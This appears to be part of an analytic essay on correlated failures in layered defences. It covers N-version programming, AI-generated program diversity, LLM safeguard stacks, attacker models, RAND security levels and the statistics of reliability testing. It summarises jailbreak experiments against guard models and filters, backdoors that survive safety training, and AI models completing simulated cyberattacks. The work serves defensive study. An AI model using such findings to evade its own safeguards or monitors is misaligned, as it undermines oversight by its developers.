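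The critics' argument about testing was stronger. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes another set of 20 programs, in which extensive testing found 61 distinct faults. Fewer than 12 percent of these showed any positive correlation between versions, and most of the shared ones were trivial mistakes that proper testing would easily catch. Only two of the shared faults were difficult, and both were caused by ambiguities in the specification. But Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that whoever writes the tests may overlook the same things as the programmers.

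An experiment led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which used 20 programs and had one of the critics on its team, also rejected independence. The departure from independence may have been much smaller than in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Based on the rounded averages in the reply, three-version votes failed roughly twice as often as they would have if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and the critics never refuted that. Nobody could infer from one experiment how far other programs would depart from independence.

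### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Larry Lee had argued in 1985 that versions can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams have no contact and the failures have no shared cause in the usual sense. Suppose that 90 percent of inputs never cause a failure, while each of the remaining 10 percent causes any given version to fail half the time. Each version then fails on 5 percent of all inputs, and the multiplication rule predicts that two versions fail together on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. They actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent, ten times as many.

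On any one hard input, the two versions fail independently. Across all inputs, their failures are correlated, because a failure means the input was hard. Once one version has failed, the chance that the other fails too rises from 5 percent to 50 percent. By the earlier identity, the correlation between the versions is about 0.47, all of it due to the mixture of easy and hard inputs.

Ghanem writes the general rule as follows. Let a(x) be the chance that version A fails on input x, and b(x) the chance that version B does. Averaged over all inputs,

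P(both fail) = average of a × average of b + Cov(a, b).

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. If each input is as hard for B as for A, the covariance equals the variance of the difficulty, which is 0.025 − 0.0025 = 0.0225 in the example. That variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which is rarely true of anything people build protection for.

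Even when some inputs are harder than others, adding versions can keep lowering the joint failure rate toward zero. In the example, each further version halves the rate, from 2.5 percent to 1.25 percent and so on, whereas it would divide the rate by 20 if failures were independent. But if 1 percent of inputs were certain to defeat every version, the rate could never fall below 1 percent, and an analyst who saw only the results could hardly tell this from a common cause.

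The covariance in the formula can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that versions built by deliberately different methods can, in principle, fail together less often than independent versions would. Suppose A fails half the time on one tenth of the inputs and B fails half the time on a different tenth. Each still fails on 5 percent overall, but they never fail together. So it makes sense to combine layers that have trouble with different things, even if none of them is especially good. Such layers are hard to find, because teams that work separately may still find the same things difficult.

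### The experiment with AI-written programs

AI models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, but used AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

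Most of the failing programs mishandled the same geometry problem. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from different companies, so the programs' apparent diversity did not prevent it.

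Ron and colleagues then tried voting with all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The average somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, was responsible for more than half of all single-program failures, and almost any two others could outvote it. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173, not so far above the trio average of 131. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, which is also the number of joint failures within each of the three languages. This suggests that a single family of mistakes, probably the circle, caused nearly all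 the failures that voting could not remove. Voting among the programs by Knight and Leveson's students had eliminated about 94 percent of failures, compared with 66 percent here.

This was still one small specification with one attempt per combination. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and combined the outputs of the rest by voting. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These gains were only 43 to 44 percent of what independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell to 27 percent for three programs and 24 percent for five.

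Changing the model's instructions had almost no effect on whether programs failed together, and changing the programming language had little effect. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. A developer who wants a second AI monitor therefore has reason to doubt that the same model with a new prompt would add much, although writing code is a different task from spotting harmful requests.

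It is less clear whether the problem grows or shrinks as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models were more distinct from those of other models. Goel and colleagues, whom Ghanem cites, found that models' mistakes are becoming more correlated as capabilities rise, and they see this as a problem for using models to oversee other models. The two groups used different tasks and measures, so both findings may be right.

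### Seven safeguards around a language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the dependence between AI safeguards directly. Their stack puts seven layers of protection around one model. The most important is a guard model, a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers. The others are two filters on the text of the request, two probes that read the protected model's internal activity, a standing instruction that encourages refusal, and a procedure that gives the model altered copies of the request and compares its answers. An automated adversary tried to get the model to comply with 100 harmful requests, and another AI model judged whether it had succeeded.

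The researchers argue that people run together three different questions about such a stack:

- Do the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the adversary tailors its wording to each?
- Do two safeguards let through the same wording? This is the question that the correlation identity answers.
- How often does the adversary succeed against the whole stack?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, two safeguards could both fail on the same request, but each only on wordings that the other would catch.

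When the adversary attacked each safeguard separately, the successes overlapped heavily, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65 for pairs without the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack several times on the model with no safeguards, and the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Because there were no safeguards in these runs, this null correlation can only reflect the requests, the attack and the grading. Five of the 21 pairs exceeded it, none by more than 0.026, and the three estimates behind the average ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that any particular pair of safeguards is especially prone to joint failure.

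Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests succeeded more easily than others, whatever protections surrounded the model, as Eckhardt and Lee would have expected. Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71 percent of the association among the pairs without the guard model. On a second model with stronger safety training, the figure was 34 percent, so the share varies between models.

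On identical wordings, the correlations were as high as 1 because two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 prompts in this test and so behaved as if they were absent. Two more almost never intervened. A correlation can look alarming merely because both layers do nothing, and Alotaibi and Ahmed sensibly recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison.

The attack on the whole stack comes closest to measuring what a developer needs to know. Because the guard model provided most of the protection, the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. The adversary succeeded on 57 percent of attempts. Counting only the requests that had beaten each of the six separately would have predicted 47 percent. Multiplying the six success rates gives only about 14 percent, partly because this counts the model's own refusals six times. On the second model, 6.3 percent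 of attempts got through the six safeguards, against a prediction of 1.3 percent. Layers can interfere with one another in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

The same was true of harmless requests. The unprotected model refused 8 percent of them. For 60 percent, at least one of the seven safeguards caused a refusal when used alone. With all seven in place, the model refused 83 percent, and it answered only two of another 400 harmless requests. Almost nobody would use such a product, and a developer who loosened the safeguards to make it usable would have to measure every miss rate again.

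Even the guard model's effectiveness depended on the adversary. It reduced the first adversary's success rate from 0.74 to 0.03. A second automated adversary, which worked differently and had about a thirtieth of the search budget, had a success rate of 0.19 against the guard model, although it did much worse than the first against all the other safeguards. Using 0.03 to calculate the combined risk from the second adversary would have underestimated it by a factor of about six, before accounting for correlation between layers. A miss rate applies to a layer against a particular adversary, and real attackers can also choose among attacks and retry.

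These figures should not be applied to current commercial systems, because the two protected models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, are small open models from 2023. The grading was also imperfect. A human reader agreed with the automated judge on only 63 of 80 answers that the judge had graded consistently, but errors of that size cannot explain the gap between 0.74 and 0.03. The method also works best on weak safeguards. A layer that blocks almost everything, which is the kind people would most like to know about, has too few misses to correlate with anything.

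### What another layer is worth

Layers that tend to fail together can still be worth combining. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a second layer reduces the joint miss rate whenever it stops anything the first lets through. Two layers that each miss 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.5, together miss 5.5 percent. That is far more than the 1 percent expected if they failed independently, but still close to half of what one layer would miss. In their own experiment, the six weaker safeguards together let through 57 percent, while the best of them alone let through 65 percent. However, they also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none of the pairs did better than its stronger member.

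Alignment methods are techniques meant to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that no single method is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so safety has to come from using several at once. If ten methods each had a 10 percent chance of failing and their failures were independent, the chance that all ten would fail would be one in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, it would still be 10 percent. Someone could justify almost any estimate between these two figures by choosing a suitable correlation.

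Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety methods against seven possible failure modes to see when the methods might fail together. The methods included training on human feedback, debates between AI systems in front of a human judge, and direct intervention in a model's internal representations. Some failure modes mainly affect one method. Debate, for instance, depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood, which matters little to the other methods. Failure modes that affect several methods are more worrying. An abrupt jump in capabilities could take a system beyond the level at which several methods work. Another shared failure mode is what they call the safety tax, the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system safe. A developer under competitive pressure might refuse to accept it for any of the methods, and that one decision would be a common cause of failure even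 if the methods had nothing technical in common.

They tentatively conclude that the methods share many failure modes, though with notable variation. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard training methods, even in combination, could fail to remove a hidden behaviour activated by a specific trigger. This is a real case of joint failure, though an artificial one, because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves.

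The rest of the argument is theoretical and gives no joint failure rate. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing, so two methods can share a failure mode without failing on the same occasion. In the example with hard inputs, both versions had exactly the same weakness, yet the second still caught half of the first one's failures. A list of shared failure modes is a good reason to distrust the figure of one in ten billion, but it does not show that the joint failure rate is close to 10 percent.

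Correlation between failures affects which methods deserve more research. Dung and Mai argue that a method that fails in unusual ways may be worth more than a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. The correlation identity supports this. Suppose the existing protection misses 10 percent of threats and a developer can add one of two methods. A method that misses only 5 percent, but has a correlation of 0.6 with the existing protection, brings the joint miss rate down to 4.4 percent. An independent method that misses 20 percent brings it down to 2 percent. These correlations are made up for illustration, and applying the comparison to real alignment methods would require measuring theirs.

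## Attackers who choose their target and keep trying

A miss rate is an average over some mixture of threats. When threats are accidental, the mixture may stay about the same from month to month, and testers can approximate it with random inputs. An attacker can instead choose inputs that cause failures. The average program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on only about 700 of a million random inputs, but anyone who knew one of those 700 could make that program fail every time.

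Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to apply reliability theory to deliberate attacks and looked for where it fails. Reliability engineers usually assume a fixed operational profile, meaning a stable set of probabilities for the inputs a system will receive. Attackers keep changing that profile as they learn about the system. They probably start with whatever they think has the best chance of success for the effort, and give up on a line of attack once it looks exhausted. Some eventually invent attacks that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start.

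Attackers also choose their route. Suppose a system has three routes into it, and attacks on them succeed 0.1, 0.1 and 5 percent of the time. A tester who tries all three equally often will measure a success rate of 1.7 percent. An attacker who knows the system will use the third route and succeed 5 percent of the time. If the owner strengthens the defenses on the other two routes, the tester's average falls slightly, but the attacker's chance stays at 5 percent. RAND makes the same point about stolen model weights, noting that a forgotten, less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. Real attackers know the system only partly, so their success rate may start closer to the tester's figure and rise as they learn more.

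### The chance that one of many attempts succeeds

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for repeated attacks on a layered defence. If each of n layers misses an attack with probability p, independently of the others, a single attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. For N independent attempts, the chance L that at least one succeeds then follows in the same way as for a list of independent threats:

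L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

With three layers that each miss 10 percent, pⁿ is 0.001, and over 1,000 attempts L = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent. More layers of the same quality help a lot:

| Layers | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds | Attempts that keep the total chance at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% | about 10 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9.5% | about 100 |
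| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | about 10,000 |

Each added layer lets the owner withstand ten times as many attempts at the same risk. Lohn's main finding is that small increases in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential increases in the number of attacks. He extends this to weak layers that each miss 43 percent of attacks. Ten of those keep the chance of a breach at 0.1 percent against five attempts, and by the formula about 25 would do the same against a million, so 15 extra layers would offset a 200,000-fold increase in attacks. But it would be hard to find 25 layers that really fail independently, and Lohn concedes that additional defences can cost money, annoy users and slow down work.

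A shared cause of failure still limits how low the risk can go. If it lets 0.1 percent of attempts past every layer, the chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts is at least 63 percent.

### When attempts depend on each other

The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. Lohn points out that this is mostly untrue of today's large automated attacks, in which the attempts against a given target typically all fail or all succeed because they repeat the same technique. A thousand copies of one attack are then little more likely to succeed than a single attempt. His formula describes attackers, perhaps AI agents, who are creative enough to make every attempt different.

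But even very different attempts share a target. Suppose there is an even chance that the system has a working bypass, meaning some way past all its layers. If a bypass exists, each attempt finds it with probability 0.2 percent, and if none exists, every attempt fails. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.1 percent, exactly as with the three layers above. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the chance of a breach is

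0.5 × (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 43 percent,

and with further attempts it approaches 50 percent, where the independent formula would approach 100.

Learning pushes the other way. Littlewood and colleagues mention an attacker who works through a finite list of passwords without repeating any. A lock with 1,000 combinations works the same way: the first try succeeds with probability 0.1 percent, but the thousandth is certain to succeed if all the others have failed. The three cases compare as follows:

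| Attempts | Independent attempts | Even chance of a bypass | Lock with 1,000 combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 50% | 100% |

After 100 attempts the three are still almost the same, so a short test could not tell the owner which of them applies.

In the bypass case, each failed attempt lowers the owner's estimate of the risk. After 1,000 failures, the probability that a bypass exists has dropped from 50 to about 12 percent, and the next attempt has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of succeeding. In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues raised the general question of whether an attacker who can spend without limit is certain to breach a system, or whether there is some chance that the system is never breached. They thought an attacker might plausibly believe that there is such a chance.

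I would not rely much on such a ceiling, though.

It lasts only as long as the system and the attackers' ideas stay the same, and any software update may open a new bypass. The 50 percent is also a judgement about a single unknown fact, so it does not average out across owners. If ten companies run the same product, either all ten have the bypass or none does. Once an attacker has found the bypass, the 0.2 percent no longer applies, because they can use it again until the owner closes it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore expect some breaches to come in clusters.

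Learning helps attackers most when they can keep their progress. Lohn considers an attacker for whom a layer, once broken, stays broken. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of breaking a layer, each layer takes ten attempts on average, so three layers take about 30. The independent formula assumes that the attacker must break all three in the same attempt, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. A fourth layer adds only ten attempts when the attacker keeps their progress, for a total of about 40, but under the independent formula it multiplies the average by ten, to 10,000.

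### Success before detection

So far the attacker could fail as often as necessary. Most owners watch for attacks and can lock out an attacker they notice. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of leading to a lockout. The remaining 97.9 percent of attempts change nothing, so only the other two outcomes matter, and the attacker wins first with probability

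0.1 / (0.1 + 2) ≈ 4.8 percent.

Unlimited patience doesn't help the attacker, because the average campaign ends after about 48 attempts. Doubling the lockout rate or halving the success rate per attempt would roughly halve the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding.

A lockout is less effective when an attacker can return under a new identity, because each identity allows a new campaign. Twenty campaigns, each with a 4.8 percent chance of success, give a 62 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The owner of an online service with free accounts should therefore worry about how many identities an attacker can obtain, as well as how many attempts each identity allows.

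Lohn combines learning and detection in an example where 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers. Each attempt has a 5 percent chance of breaking a layer and a 5 percent chance of being detected. An attacker fails 15 × 19 = 285 times on average before breaking the last layer, and the chance of staying undetected through 285 attempts is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Lohn therefore puts the chance that any of the 100,000 succeeds at less than 5 percent. By his figures, doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate would cut this chance to about 1 in 100 million.

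These figures are far too favourable to the defender because they assume every attacker has average luck. Some attackers need many fewer than 285 attempts, and among 100,000 attackers, whether anyone succeeds depends on the lucky ones. A better estimate uses the chance that an attacker gets past each layer before being detected. At each layer, an attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time, and it fails and leads to detection 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 percent of the time. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. The attacker therefore gets past the layer undetected with probability 5 / 9.75, or about 51 percent, and past all 15 layers about once in 22,000 campaigns. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one success is about 99 percent.

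Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Doubling the number of layers would reduce the 99 percent to about 0.02 percent, and doubling the detection rate would reduce it to about 1 percent. But an owner who had relied on the original 5 percent would have badly underestimated the risk.

In another of Lohn's models, detection depends on time. The defender finds intruders at a rate λ and each layer delays them by a time τ, so an attack gets past n layers undetected with probability e^(−λτn). If λτ = 1, the defender finds one intruder, on average, in the time it takes to break one layer. With eight layers, an attack then succeeds about 1 time in 3,000. If AI made both sides twice as fast, this probability would not change, although attackers could fit in more attacks. If it made only the attackers twice as fast, the probability would rise to about 1 in 55.

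### Measuring effort

All these calculations need a success rate per attempt, which an owner seldom knows. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by the effort that a breach requires. They thought calendar time unsuitable because a system that nobody attacks may run indefinitely without a breach. Effort covers money, working time, skill and experience, including work that the owner never sees, such as practice on a different system. If E is the effort that the next breach takes, then

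R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. An owner might say, for example, that the system has a 90 percent chance of withstanding an attack that costs $100,000. In the bypass example, R(e) would never fall below 50 percent.

Attackers' effort is hard to measure. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward. Money is the easiest part of effort to count, but RAND warns that cost estimates mislead when the attacker is a state. A state may spend $500,000 developing a capability and then use it in 50 operations, at an average of $10,000 each. The extra cost of the next operation may be even lower.

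Effort may not add up across attackers either. In the simplest model, many small attacks are equivalent to a few large ones with the same total effort, but Littlewood and colleagues doubt this is reasonable. A thousand amateurs with $1,000 each have as much money as one criminal group with $1 million, but the amateurs may all try the same few things.

### RAND's security levels

RAND bundles the components of effort into five classes of attacker and defines a security level by the class that a system can withstand. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, use the same classes:

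| Level | Class of attacker | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million |
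| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion |

The insiders in the third class have much less money and expertise than the criminal groups, but they already have access.

A security level is easier to act on than a probability because it comes with a list of measures. RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Eight layers probably can't all be independent, for the same reasons that apply to any stack of safeguards.

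The levels are also vague about how often the defence would hold. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the corresponding attackers, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. Neither phrase accounts for repeated operations. If a system has a 90 percent chance of stopping each operation and faces five in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent.

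The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into a standard for AI data centres.

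### Can an attack have a probability?

One might object that giving a probability for an attack is meaningless, because an attack is somebody's decision. Unlike a coin, an attacker may well change their behaviour after reading the owner's estimate.

Littlewood and colleagues treat probability as a measure of a particular person's uncertainty. A system's owner may know it well but not know the attacker's next move, while the attacker knows the plan of attack but not how the system will respond, so the two can reasonably give different probabilities for the same breach. To the owner, an unforeseen attack also looks much like an unforeseen accident, and engineers routinely assign probabilities to accidents.

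A more practical approach is to assume that a particular attacker will try, then estimate their chance of success. An owner might say, "If ten professionals with $1 million try to steal the weights within the next year, they have a 10 percent chance of success." The owner specifies an attacker, a budget and a period without having to predict whether anyone will try. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use their levels conditionally, to work out what it would take to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. The attackers still make choices during the operation, but the estimator can assume that they pick the best route their knowledge and budget allow.

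To get an unconditional figure, the owner also needs the chance that such an attempt takes place. If that chance is 30 percent, the annual risk from one such attempt is 0.3 × 10 percent = 3 percent. The objection still largely applies to the 30 percent, which depends on what the attackers hope to gain and on the defences themselves, since good protection may lead them to choose another target. An owner who cannot justify any figure for the chance of an attempt can assume that it will happen and plan for the 10 percent.

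### How quickly an estimate ages

A conditional estimate also needs a date, because the same budget buys more capability over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tracks this with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

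In May, a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10. If both versions had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would arise about 37 percent of the time. The two scores alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better, although its success on the second simulation makes an improvement more likely.

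The longer trend is clearer. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, but that it is unclear whether their results reflect a new, faster trend.

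These results don't give the probability of a breach at a real company. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The results therefore bear on the attacker's chance of success in the earlier race, but not on the chance of a lockout. Without lockouts, repeated attempts greatly improve the attacker's odds. At a true success rate of 30 percent, five independent runs would give an 83 percent chance of at least one complete attack. AISI's limit on how much text the model could process also matters, because the model was still improving when it reached that limit.

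Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes another reason some sceptics give for doubt, which is that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but we can't infer much about rare events from a short quiet period, and in July OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

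Capabilities also spread to weaker attackers. In July 2026, AISI estimated that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. An owner who estimates the risk from an attacker with $10,000 may therefore have to revise that estimate within half a year, even if the system hasn't changed.

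## What testing can show about a failure rate

Most of the miss rates so far have been assumptions. A developer can try to measure one by running test attempts against a layer and counting how many get through. The best possible result is that none do, and how much this shows depends on the number of attempts.

Suppose that a layer really misses 1 percent of attempts. It stops any single attempt with probability 0.99, so it stops n independent attempts in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. For n = 299 this is just under 5 percent. A tester who sees 299 clean attempts can therefore claim a miss rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a layer any worse than that would produce such a run less than 1 time in 20. For a claimed miss rate p, the number of clean trials needed is

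n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The approximation works for small p because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which explains the 4,602 demands in Bishop and colleagues' example.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
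| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% reliable | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% reliable | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% reliable | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The rule also applies to operating time. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a system needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy. An advisory annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses the same arithmetic, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. For the strictest of the standard's four levels, the annex specifies 300,000 failure-free demands or three billion failure-free hours at 95 percent confidence.

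A layer has a good chance of passing a test that allows no misses in 299 attempts only if its true miss rate is far below the 1 percent the tester wants to rule out. If its true miss rate is 0.5 percent, it will miss at least one attempt, and so fail, about 78 percent of the time. Even at 0.1 percent, it will fail about one time in four.

### What one failure does

If one of the 299 attempts gets through, the tester's confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent drops from 95 to 80 percent. The tester can still be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below about 1.6 percent.

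The table allows one failure in 473 attempts, but only if the tester planned 473 attempts from the start. A tester who stops at 299 if the run is clean, and continues to 473 only after a failure, gives the layer two chances to pass. A layer with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent would pass this procedure about 7.6 percent of the time, so the real confidence is about 92 percent. More extensions would lower it further.

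Most developers would rather fix the fault than accept a weaker claim. But the fix produces a new system, and the earlier trials are only indirect evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so to be confident in the repair from testing alone, developers must run the program for a long time again.

### Testing against many threats

An operator with 100 threats, each arising once a year, needs a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000 against each to keep the total risk at 1 percent a year. Showing this with 95 percent confidence for a single threat takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, or about three million for the whole list. To be 95 percent confident that all 100 miss rates are that low, a cautious operator would need about 7.6 million trials.

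An operator who cares only about the total risk can run far fewer trials. One trial of every threat counts as a simulated year. After 299 simulated years without a failure, the operator can claim with 95 percent confidence that the chance of any failure in a year is below 1 percent. That takes 29,900 trials, about a hundredth of the three million.

The smaller test is enough for accidents that keep occurring in the same proportions across routes, but not for an attacker who can choose among the 100 routes. Even 299 clean trials on each route are consistent with a miss rate of nearly 1 percent on any one of them. If a route does have that miss rate, an attacker who finds it and tries it 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

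### Test miles for self-driving cars

The best-known application of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which RAND's Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. US traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

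That distance shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. To measure their actual death rate to within 20 percent, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Real fleets have since provided evidence without driving nearly so far. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers. The cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone. Injuries are common enough for that distance to show a difference, subject to doubts about the benchmarks and about a company assessing its own product, but deaths are too rare. A fleet as deadly as human drivers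 would average about 0.6 deaths over that distance and would have none about 54 percent of the time. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries requires assuming that the two kinds of crash have similar causes.

### Predicting from a clean record

A confidence limit does not directly give the chance that the system will survive its next year. For that, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. They tried to represent complete ignorance by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible at the start. If a program then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

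t₀ / (t + t₀).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of surviving another 10 hours is 99 percent, and its chance of surviving another million is 0.1 percent. If the program had failed once during the first 1,000 hours and nobody had changed it, the formula would be squared, and the chance of surviving another 1,000 hours would fall from one half to one quarter.

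An observer with no other knowledge who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first watch a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this ignorance is rather unrealistic. The prior that represents it gives a failure every minute the same initial weight as one every century, while engineers know something about the systems they build. But this prior also reproduces the rule of three exactly, and reasonable alternatives don't close a gap of several factors of ten.

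A strong prior belief can make up the difference between what testing shows and what is required. In one example, the system must have a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the testers have time for only 1,000 hours. If the test produces no failures, an observer can reach 50 percent only by having started at about 46 percent. The test adds about four percentage points, so nearly all the observer's confidence comes from the prior belief.

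So the prior belief needs its own evidence, and the obvious source is the development method's record. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects. A good record followed by a test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

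Some complex software is extremely reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches in the US reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Their owners could know this because many copies had been in use for a long time. Someone deciding whether to switch on the first copy of a system doesn't have that evidence.

### Diminishing returns from debugging

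Developers usually find failures in testing and fix them, so the program improves as they go. Statistical models called reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable it has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
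| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | about 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because faults differ in how often they cause failures. Testers tend to find the frequent ones first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them lowers the failure rate less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Each of these faults adds little to the failure rate, but a program with thousands of them could still fail regularly, and testers would be unlikely to find most of them.

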